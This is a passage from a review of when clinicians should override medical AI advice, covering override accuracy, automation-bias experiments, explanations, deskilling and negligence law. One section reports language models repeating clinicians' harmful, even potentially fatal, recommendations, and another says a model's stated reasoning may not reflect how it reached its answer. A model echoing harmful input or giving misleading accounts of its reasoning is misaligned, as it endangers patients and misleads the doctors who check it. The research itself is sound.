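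When hospitals review overrides, they need to separate those that followed patients' own choices from the rest. If 40 of 100 overrides were of this kind, those 40 aren't evidence that the system is inaccurate, and the hospital shouldn't count them as clinicians' mistakes if the patients later do badly.

### Who has to prove what

Bjerring and Busch put the burden of proof on the clinician, who should follow a superior system unless she can justify doing otherwise. Pozzi and colleagues reply that this assumes the system's superiority. That assumption matters in imaging, where the size of AI's lead depends on which results are compared. In a 2019 review that Mishra describes, AI systems had an average sensitivity of 88.6% and specificity of 93.9%, compared with 79.4% and 88.1% for clinicians. When the comparison included only the best results from studies that tested both on the same patients,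 the figures were 87.0% and 92.5% for the systems and 86.4% and 90.5% for the clinicians. Newer systems may have a larger lead, but a hospital that wants its clinicians to defer should first show that the system it bought is better than they are.

Once the hospital has done this, the record also indicates how good a clinician's reason has to be:

odds that she is right = (her share of correct disagreements / the system's share) × likelihood ratio of her reason

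The likelihood ratio is how often the clinician has such a reason when she is right, divided by how often she has one when the system is right. In the earlier example, the system was right in 180 of the 260 disagreements and the clinician in 80, so an override is more likely to be right than wrong only if the ratio is above 2.25. If the system is right in 90% of disagreements, the ratio must be above 9. If each is right equally often, a ratio above 1 is enough. These figures apply when all errors are equally bad, and a different action threshold would change them.

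The clinician's own accuracy also matters, but it can be hard to take into account. Mishra imagines three clinicians who are 70%, 80% and 90% accurate and who all make the same estimate of a patient's chance of having a disease. If that estimate is 30%, and a system with a sensitivity and specificity of 75% then reports the disease, all three should raise it to 56% by Bayes' rule. Mishra finds this hard to accept, because the best clinician, who is more accurate than the system, would give its result as much weight as the worst clinician, who is less accurate than the system.

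Bayes' rule gives the right answer if all three estimates are well calibrated. But a less accurate clinician's estimate of 30% is more likely to be badly calibrated, so she has more reason to doubt it, and few clinicians know how good their estimates are.

Some philosophers say that in a disagreement, whoever reasoned correctly from the evidence may keep her belief. Mishra objects that a clinician can't easily tell whether she did. This is a good argument for preferring reasons that a colleague could check at the time, such as a diluted blood sample, over reasons that only the outcome can confirm.

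PE-TER isn't a superior system, so Dr Parker doesn't start with the burden of proof if she overrides it. She still owes her patient a reason for whichever treatment she chooses, even if it is the one PE-TER recommends.

### Deciding in advance or at the bedside

A hospital could list acceptable reasons for an override before clinicians start using a system. This would make their decisions more consistent and help the hospital learn which reasons are sound. For example, if clinicians overrode a diagnostic system 200 times in a year and the hospital later established the correct diagnoses, it could check which reasons most often led to correct overrides.

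| Reason given | Overrides | Clinician right | Net change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty data | 50 | 45 | +40 |
| Patient unlike those in the tests | 60 | 36 | +12 |
| Experience alone | 90 | 27 | −36 |
| All overrides | 200 | 108 | +16 |

Overall, the overrides help slightly, which hides the harm done by those based on experience alone. The hospital could ask clinicians to re-examine the patient or call a colleague before they next override the AI for that reason.

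The argument for letting the clinician decide is that no list can include every exceptional circumstance that justifies an override. If a patient's wife is in hospital and can't look after him at home, but the form has no box for this, the clinician may tick a false reason or send him home anyway. The hospital therefore needs to accept unlisted reasons, and could ask for a one-sentence explanation to review later.

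Exceptions the hospital can foresee are better handled in the software. If a system is unreliable for pregnant patients, the hospital should stop it from producing outputs for them, because clinicians will sometimes forget to override it. Clinicians' judgment is most useful for facts that nobody anticipated and for choices that depend on what the patient wants.

### A bedside framework and a hospital algorithm

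Réa-Neto and Vieira propose a bedside procedure, mainly for doctors who use large language models in intensive care. For high-risk decisions, the doctor first writes her own summary of the problem. She then asks the model for several possible diagnoses and for any data that contradict the one she favours. She checks the answers against the patient's physiology and any recommended treatments against reliable sources. If she and the model still disagree, she decides, records the disagreement and revisits it with her team if the stakes are high. The final decision should reflect the patient's values.

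In their example, a 74-year-old woman has spent ten days on a ventilator with Covid pneumonia when her oxygen level falls and stops responding to treatment. A blood test and a heart scan point to a pulmonary embolism. The model adds two rarer possibilities, air in the bloodstream and fragments of a tumour. The doctors think air is unlikely because nobody has recently moved her central line, opened the ventilator circuit or operated on her chest. They think a tumour is unlikely because she has no known cancer and her scans show no sign of one. They keep to their plan to give anticoagulants.

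These are good reasons because another doctor could check them. But the example is easy, since the model also lists embolism as a possibility and its other suggestions are weak. The framework is less helpful when the doctor and the model favor different treatments and there is a plausible case for each. It calls for the doctor to resolve the disagreement but doesn't specify how strong her reason must be. Réa-Neto and Vieira present the framework as an untested proposal.

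In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu start from the system rather than the patient. Their algorithm places the system in one of three categories, based on whether there is scientific support for using it, whether it would work in the hospital, and how its likely harms compare with its benefits.

| Category | Examples | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
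| Standard use (minimal risk) | Writing discharge summaries, analysing diagnostic images | Regular monitoring, with little human review of outputs |
| Innovative use (moderate risk) | Emergency triage, allocating livers for transplant | Ethics committee approval, human review and a comparative study |
| Experimental use (high risk) | Selecting embryos for IVF | Ethics committee approval, continuous human review and early clinical studies |

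Oversight can also change as evidence builds up. A surgeon using Consent-GPT, a hypothetical chatbot that seeks patients' consent to surgery, would at first review every patient's consent. Later, staff might review only the conversations that the chatbot, a clinician or the patient flagged as difficult.

The categories can exclude clinicians from cases where an override would help. Allen and colleagues list missed rare conditions as a risk of image analysis, yet they place image analysis in the category with the least human review. Their risk formula also gives uncertain benefits too much weight. It multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity and by uncertainty, defined as one divided by confidence, and treats benefits the same way. If confidence in a benefit falls from 100% to 50%, the calculated benefit doubles when it should shrink.

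A hospital could use the Oxford algorithm to help decide which outputs a clinician must review, and the critical-care framework to help the clinician review them. The hospital would still have to measure which kinds of override improve on the system's output.

### What obstetricians and midwives accept

*AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* (Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou, 2024) reports interviews with eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about AI that reads fetal heart traces. These traces record the baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions during labour and help staff decide whether to intervene, for example with a caesarean. The interviews centred on OxSys, a system built with data from 60,000 births. It was still in development, so no participant had used it in the study.

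Several of the reasons participants gave for not relying on a system alone match those above. One obstetrician wanted to see "the whole clinical picture" rather than just the trace. A midwife wanted to know which groups researchers had tested the system on and when it didn't work. Another described noticing something slightly different about a woman and acting on instinct. Participants mostly didn't care whether a company or a university had developed the system, as long as it worked, so few of them would have accepted distrust of the developer as a reason.

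They also wanted the system to consider more of the clinical picture. One obstetrician said that staff currently read the trace and then consider the mother's temperature, the progress of labour and other risks, and that a single combined score would make more sense. If developers provide one, clinicians will less often have information that the system lacks, but they will have to avoid adjusting for a fever that the score already includes.

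Interviews with thirteen people who hadn't used the system can't show how clinicians would behave with it, and Dlugatch and colleagues say it is unclear whether the participants' confidence in their own authority would last. One obstetrician said of risk, "I don't want low risk, I want none", and participants also mentioned fear of litigation. The interviews suggest that clinicians who think this way may override reassuring outputs more readily than alarms. OxSys is meant to prevent unnecessary interventions as well as detect babies in danger, but it would prevent few such interventions if staff intervened whenever they felt uneasy about an all-clear.

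## Whether clinicians can tell good AI advice from bad

The right to override AI advice protects patients only if clinicians reject wrong advice more often than correct advice, and by a wide margin if the system is usually correct when it and the clinician disagree. Most experiments on this have used written cases, stored images or simulators, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Only a few studies have followed clinicians treating real patients.

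### How often an override is right

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 exam-style questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answers and could change their own. CORA is a language model that searches textbooks, guidelines and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one did worse with CORA than alone.

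The next table compares their disagreements with CORA to those from the melanoma study that Wies and colleagues tabulated. It covers only cases in which either the physician or the system, but not both, was right at first.

| | Dermatology questions | Melanoma images |
|---|---|---|
| System wrong, physician right at first | 48 | 146 |
| Physician rejected the wrong advice | 31 (65%) | 82 (56%) |
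| System right, physician wrong at first | 171 | 359 |
| Physician rejected the right advice | 61 (36%) | 160 (45%) |
| Share of these overrides that were right | 34% | 34% |

In both studies the physicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not enough for their overrides to help. On the dermatology questions, they were 1.8 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Because CORA was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements, that ratio had to exceed 3.6 for overrides to improve accuracy. If the physicians had always taken CORA's answer, they would have got 87.5% of the questions right.

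Exam questions may make overrides look worse than they are. One of the best reasons for a physician to override a system is that she knows a decisive fact it lacks. This sometimes happens at the bedside, but it can't happen with an exam question, which contains everything needed to answer it.

### Planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) deliberately inserted errors into AI advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions with errors in three of the six cases.

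The physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases for the physicians with flawed recommendations and 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases in which the advice had no errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed recommendations named the right diagnosis about 62% of the time in the other three. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group did so. The effect on those who read a flawed recommendation may therefore have been larger.

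The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. It had no untrained group either, and the course may have prevented some mistakes. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover.

Radiologists had shown the same weakness two years earlier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy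 fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often.

Studies that plant errors in AI output can show how clinicians respond to a wrong output, but not how much harm a particular system would do, because the planted errors are far more common than errors should be in practice. In the crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Readers corrected 477 of their own mistakes with its help, but in 32 readings they gave a wrong diagnosis for a case they got right without it. In 12 of those 32, they had adopted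 the AI's error.

AI advice can also introduce more errors than it corrects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The important question was whether the percentage was above 25%. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a correct judgment in 38. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

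Time pressure may have a different effect when the AI agrees with the clinician. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites a pathology experiment in which AI advice that matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate reinforced it. The reinforcement was weaker under time pressure, perhaps because hurried pathologists paid less attention to the advice.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Intensive care doctors were much better at rejecting advice that was obviously dangerous. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) tested 38 of them in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressors for six patients with sepsis, saw an AI recommendation for each patient and could then change the doses. For two of the patients, the AI recommended a sudden underdose or overdose that an independent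 panel of intensivists had agreed was unsafe.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe ones, they either stopped the recommendation or asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Junior doctors asked for such an opinion more often than senior doctors did (65% compared with 25%).

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. They looked at the AI's screen more when its recommendation was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanation or spend significantly more time rechecking the patient's chart and monitor. They seem to have recognised a bad dose from what they already knew, which would be harder if the error were subtle.

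In one of the unsafe scenarios, the nurse also tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the recommendation. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop an unsafe recommendation but then let it go ahead.

A third of the recommendations in this study were unsafe, but a better system would make fewer unsafe ones. If only 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would, at the same rates, stop about 42 of those and about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation may do no harm, because the doctor can choose another safe dose. But if the system is better than the doctors, their patients lose some of the benefit. The doctors also told the researchers that they normally set a target blood pressure and let the nurse adjust the drug, rather than setting hourly doses themselves.

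### Taking part of a recommendation

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while using recommendations from the AI Clinician. The cases came from real patients' records, but the clinicians weren't treating those patients. Some clinicians ignored the system throughout, and others accepted at least part of every recommendation. A third group accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. A fourth group negotiated, following one part of a recommendation while changing, rejecting or delaying another.

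It is harder to judge whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad when they accept part of a recommendation and change the rest. The AI Clinician chooses among 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels, and it estimates the value of each combination as a whole. A clinician who takes its fluid dose but halves the vasopressor gives a treatment that the system may have rated poorly. She may be right, since she can see that the patient is waterlogged and the system can't. But a hospital that records only "accepted" or "rejected" can't learn whether her change was an improvement.

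Explanations made these clinicians more confident without changing how often they chose what the system recommended. A hospital that judged the explanations by how much clinicians liked them would have missed this.

### Doctors working with a language model

The rejection rates above don't show whether doctors do better overall with AI than without it. In a randomised trial of 50 doctors, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors scored only two points higher on diagnostic cases with GPT-4 than without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

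A second trial by Goh and colleagues tested doctors on choosing what to do next for a patient. Using GPT-4 raised their scores to about the level GPT-4 reached alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of this research, notes that they also took longer. In a third trial it describes, by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but again they did not clearly do better than the AI alone. The review adds that studies of assisted diagnosis show a benefit on average, but that many have a substantial risk of bias and that studies with disappointing results may be missing.

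Doctors might gain little from AI because they ask it poor questions or disregard its good answers. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found evidence of the second problem. They gave 101 American generalist physicians six cases each, which other doctors had reconstructed from real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians did better with AI, but worse than leading models alone.

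In the chats, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate steps that the physician left out of the plan. If the physicians had added every step it suggested, including the bad ones, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI's. Part of that gain may come from the scoring, because the specialists rated each step only on medical benefit and harm to the patient and ignored cost. A long plan could therefore score well even if no clinic had time to carry it out.

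Many physicians barely used the AI, and those who used it did better than those who didn't. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest because the physicians chose whether to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without a tool that checked their notes during the visit and warned them about possible errors. The study covered 39,849 visits by real patients at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes, so it isn't clear that avoiding these errors improved their health. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped write the study.

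### Why radiologists gain less than they could

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues asked 180 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various findings on chest X-rays from past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw an AI's estimates, sometimes the patient's clinical history, sometimes both and sometimes neither. The history improved their readings, but on average the AI's estimates didn't, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

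Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those that Bayes' rule would give, and found that the radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the two estimates as independent, although both came from the same image.

The second mistake is counting shared evidence twice. Suppose the radiologist's own reading multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 4 and the AI's reading multiplies them by 9. If the readings are independent, she should multiply the odds by 36. But if both are based on the same shadow, the correct multiplier may be little more than 9. A radiologist who makes this mistake becomes too confident whenever the AI's reading matches hers.

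Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either the AI or a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. Their conclusion concerns accuracy on one kind of image and does not address responsibility to the patient. Radiologists who use one system for months and see how their cases turn out might also weigh its advice better than radiologists in an experiment do.

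### Whether explanations expose errors

If clinicians could see why a system gave its output, they might notice when the reasons are bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them about three possible causes. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

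The researchers also used deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians also saw heat maps that highlighted irrelevant features, which could have revealed the bias. The 2.3-point difference could be due to chance.

Language models can explain their answers in words, which clinicians may find easier to check than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases with scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table depend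 on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

| Advice shown | Accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists matched a correct diagnosis | Radiologists matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, since radiologists who saw the list usually went along with a wrong first choice. The comparison with the single diagnosis does not support it, because radiologists matched the AI's wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without the reasoning.

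The step-by-step group also received more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. One analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Another, limited to cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, found no significant benefit. With only 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, the study is too small to settle the question.

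A language model's stated reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer. For this reason, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, want to discourage developers from presenting that reasoning to users as an explanation. They argue that text resembling human thought makes a system seem to understand, and therefore seem more worth deferring to, but they report no experiment of their own. A doctor can still check whether an argument is medically sound without knowing whether it caused the answer. The danger is greater when she treats the stated reasoning as evidence of what the system considered, for instance that it allowed for the patient's kidney disease.

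Citations raise a similar problem. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer. This check was useful, because CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supporting source and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But when CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right gave up their own answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. The numbers are small, and some physicians may have judged the source supportive because CORA had already persuaded them.

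### Seeing the advice first or second

In August 2026, Xu and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its answers in plain language. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, the explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Medical students were more likely than experienced doctors to accept wrong advice.

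Physicians deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view, especially if it came with an explanation. This supports the advice of Rosenbacke and others to make a diagnosis before looking at the output.

But more deference isn't always worse. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people whose initial answer was wrong adopted the AI's correct advice only about a third of the time. Asking doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice protects patients from a poor system, but it also makes doctors less likely to accept correct advice from a good one.

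The best order may therefore depend on the system's record. A hospital that has just installed a system doesn't yet know how often the output is wrong, so its clinicians should answer before they see the output. The hospital can then also count every disagreement, including those in which the clinician switches to the system's answer.

### Warning clinicians and withholding outputs

Another way to help clinicians is to warn them when a particular output is doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six written cases. In three of the cases, ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on medical tests. For each recommendation, they saw a traffic light and a numerical rating, based on the ratings of three other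 language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is promising, but the trial tested the cues together, so its results don't show which of them helped. Errors that researchers plant may also be easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes itself. If all the models learned the same mistake from the same sources, the light could be green when the advice is wrong.

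A system could instead withhold an output when it is likely to be wrong. For this to be safe, clinicians told that the system has abstained should decide as they would have without it. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), again using cases of hospital patients. The clinicians were right 66% of the time without AI and 56% of the time when they saw wrong predictions. When the system withheld those predictions and told the clinicians so, they were right 64% of the time.

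Withholding wrong predictions therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. They missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they did with no AI. Tang and Chen (2026) summarize this result in *OmniMed-Jev* as "deferral relocates error rather than removing it". The clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

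EchoGo Pro, which is already in use, rejected the heart scans of about a quarter of the patients in the trial that Mahdavi and colleagues analysed. If cardiologists read a rejection as mildly reassuring, some of those patients could miss treatment. Telling cardiologists that the system made no assessment might prevent this, but Jabbour and colleagues' result is a reason to test the wording before relying on it.

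### When the clinician misleads the system

A clinician can also make an AI's output worse before judging it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* describes simulated chats about 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using 21 versions of eight models. Each model first analysed a case alone, then received the same case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

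When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models gave it 20.4 percentage points more often, though some of them may have just repeated it from the list. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, they gave it 5.4 points less often on average. The rate fell 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, but hardly changed for two versions of Gemini 3 Pro.

The misleading lists also included harmful recommendations. GPT-4o repeated about 90% of those that medical experts thought could cause severe harm and 78% of those they thought could cause death. Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 31% and 11%. Even a doctor who is good at rejecting bad advice may see no reason to reject such a reply, because it matches her own view.

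Two remedies worked in the simulations. In the three models tested, telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the diagnostic accuracy lost to misleading input. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs reduced the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% on average. A simpler precaution is for the doctor to write down her own diagnosis, ask the model for one without revealing hers, and then compare the two.

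### Loss of skill

Clinicians might become worse at judging outputs the longer they work with them. The best-known evidence comes from patients at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared the colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before and 22.4% after.

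The study covered 1,443 patients and 19 experienced doctors. It wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the earlier and later patients, or other changes at the centres, may explain some of the drop. The results also don't show whether the doctors lost skill or attention. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search less carefully without it, and might recover after a few days, whereas lost skill would take longer to rebuild.

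Either would make clinicians less able to override AI later. When a colonoscopy system misses a growth, only the doctor can find it, and a doctor who has become worse at finding growths without AI will probably also miss more of the ones the system misses. Experience protected the physicians in Xu's study, the radiologists in Dratsch's and, to some extent, the hospitals that rely on them. Today's trainees may never gain the same experience if an AI answers first from the start of their careers.

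The evidence about trainees is weaker. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may accept a model's first answer and stop generating their own diagnoses, but it relies largely on opinion papers and surveys. It also notes that structured help from a model can improve their immediate performance, so a trainee's results with AI may not show what she can't do without it. A training hospital could check by having trainees work through some past cases without AI each month and comparing their scores over time.

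## How law and professional rules weigh on the choice

A clinician who thinks an output is probably wrong may still follow it because she fears a lawsuit. Courts have decided so few claims about medical AI that lawyers mostly have to predict the result from older cases. In general, a patient who sues has to show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of care, and that this caused his injury. A decision that turns out badly isn't negligent if it was reasonable at the time.

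### How an English court might judge Dr Parker

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies two leading English cases to AI. In *Bolam* (1957), doctors gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint, and he was severely injured. Doctors at the time disagreed about these precautions, and the hospital was found not negligent. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did, even if other doctors would have acted differently. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can reject a common practice that lacks one.

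Dr Parker would probably have a good defence whether she followed PE-TER or overrode it. The guidelines leave treatment of small clots to the physician's discretion, so responsible doctors would support either plan. But English law also requires her to tell the patient about significant risks and alternatives. If she never mentioned anticoagulants and he would have chosen them, he might have a claim even though monitoring was medically reasonable.

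The patient must also show that a different decision would probably have prevented his injury. If the clot harms him and anticoagulants prevent 90% of such harm, he can argue that they would probably have prevented it. If they prevent only 40%, his claim will usually fail even if Dr Parker was careless.

Berz also considers a clinician who follows a diagnostic tool's wrong output. The tool misses a brain tumour, she doesn't investigate further, and the delay causes irreversible harm. If the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, had recommended the tool, her reliance on it would normally be reasonable. It would be harder to defend if she had used the tool on a patient it wasn't designed for, or had overlooked symptoms that pointed to a tumour. When the possible harm is grave and the output comes without an intelligible reason,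 she may also need to check it with conventional tests.

### When a clinician must follow the system

Berz thinks a clinician who rejected an output that proved correct should be liable only if three conditions are met. Regulators must have approved the system for this use. NICE or a similar body must have endorsed it, or the profession must have accepted it. The system must also be transparent, meaning that clinicians know its limits before they use it and can understand in clinical terms why it produced a particular output.

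If a system meets these conditions, a clinician who rejects its output should have to explain why, and unease alone would not be enough. She could say that the patient was outside the group the system was designed for, that he refused the treatment after hearing the risks, or that there was evidence that the system was biased against patients like him.

Berz argues that greater accuracy alone does not create a duty to follow a system. Clinicians can rarely judge whether the developers' data represent their own patients, and a system that is better on average may be worse for a minority. She also argues that a system may outperform the average doctor but not a particular one. In her view, a patient would have to show that the system's superiority was decisive for that particular patient and doctor to prove negligence.

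Berz's point about minorities is a good reason to check how a system performs on different groups. Her argument about the individual doctor is weaker because, as she herself explains, English law compares a doctor with an ordinary skilled member of the profession. A doctor who believes she is better than average would need some evidence of that to justify ignoring a superior system.

The transparency condition may also be too strict. In Jabbour's experiment with biased models, heat maps did little to help clinicians notice the bias, and Berz accepts that such tools can overwhelm users. Suppose NICE endorses an opaque melanoma classifier after excellent trial results. A dermatologist who ignores its alarm and does no biopsy could hardly defend herself by saying only that the classifier had no heat map.

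### Persistent refusal of a better tool

Michael Froomkin and two co-authors predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would go further than Berz wants. In a passage that Berz quotes, they wrote that once a machine was "demonstrably superior to human diagnosticians", the law would require its use in some areas of diagnosis. They saw this as a danger because it could push doctors to rely too heavily on machines.

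Such a duty has some precedent. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held two ophthalmologists liable for not giving a young woman a simple test for glaucoma. The profession didn't routinely test patients under 40, but the court thought the test was so cheap and harmless that reasonable care required it. Few American courts have followed this decision. Berz notes that English courts have used the *Bolitho* test to question doctors who didn't use available diagnostic technology when there was a small chance of serious harm.

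Berz and Froomkin agree on much of this. Berz accepts that a tool that is optional now may become part of ordinary competence. Once NICE has endorsed a tool and most hospitals use it, a radiologist who never looks at its output will struggle to defend missing a cancer that the tool would have flagged. They disagree mainly about the period before endorsement, when trials already show that a tool is better but no official body has assessed it.

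During that time, the law should probably treat hospitals and clinicians differently. Buying a system is expensive, and Berz reports that the National Health Service has identified 29 compliance steps for introducing AI, 20 of them required by law. A doctor can't be negligent for failing to use a system her hospital hasn't bought. But she has little excuse for ignoring an output that is already on her screen and takes ten seconds to read, if good trials support the system. A duty to consider an output is easier to justify than a duty to obey it, because she could still override it for a good reason.

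A court would judge a clinician's treatment of one patient rather than her general attitude to AI. But if she has rejected every output for a year without recording a reason, the patient's lawyer can argue that she didn't really consider the output for this patient.

### How mock jurors and medical experts judge overrides

Because real cases are so few, researchers have asked people to judge imaginary ones. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The adults acted as jurors. The physicians acted as medical experts, because German courts appoint independent experts whose opinions are often decisive.

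All participants read about Ella, a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consults the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and Ella is harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

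| Dose Ella received | Dose the AI recommended | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints one physicians' rating as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

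Among the Americans, the doctor's rating was 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whether or not it was the standard dose. Giving the standard dose raised her rating by 0.29 points. A doctor who gave a nonstandard dose after the AI recommended the standard one got neither increase and received the lowest rating. Even this rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so rejecting the AI's advice made the doctor look less reasonable but not clearly negligent.

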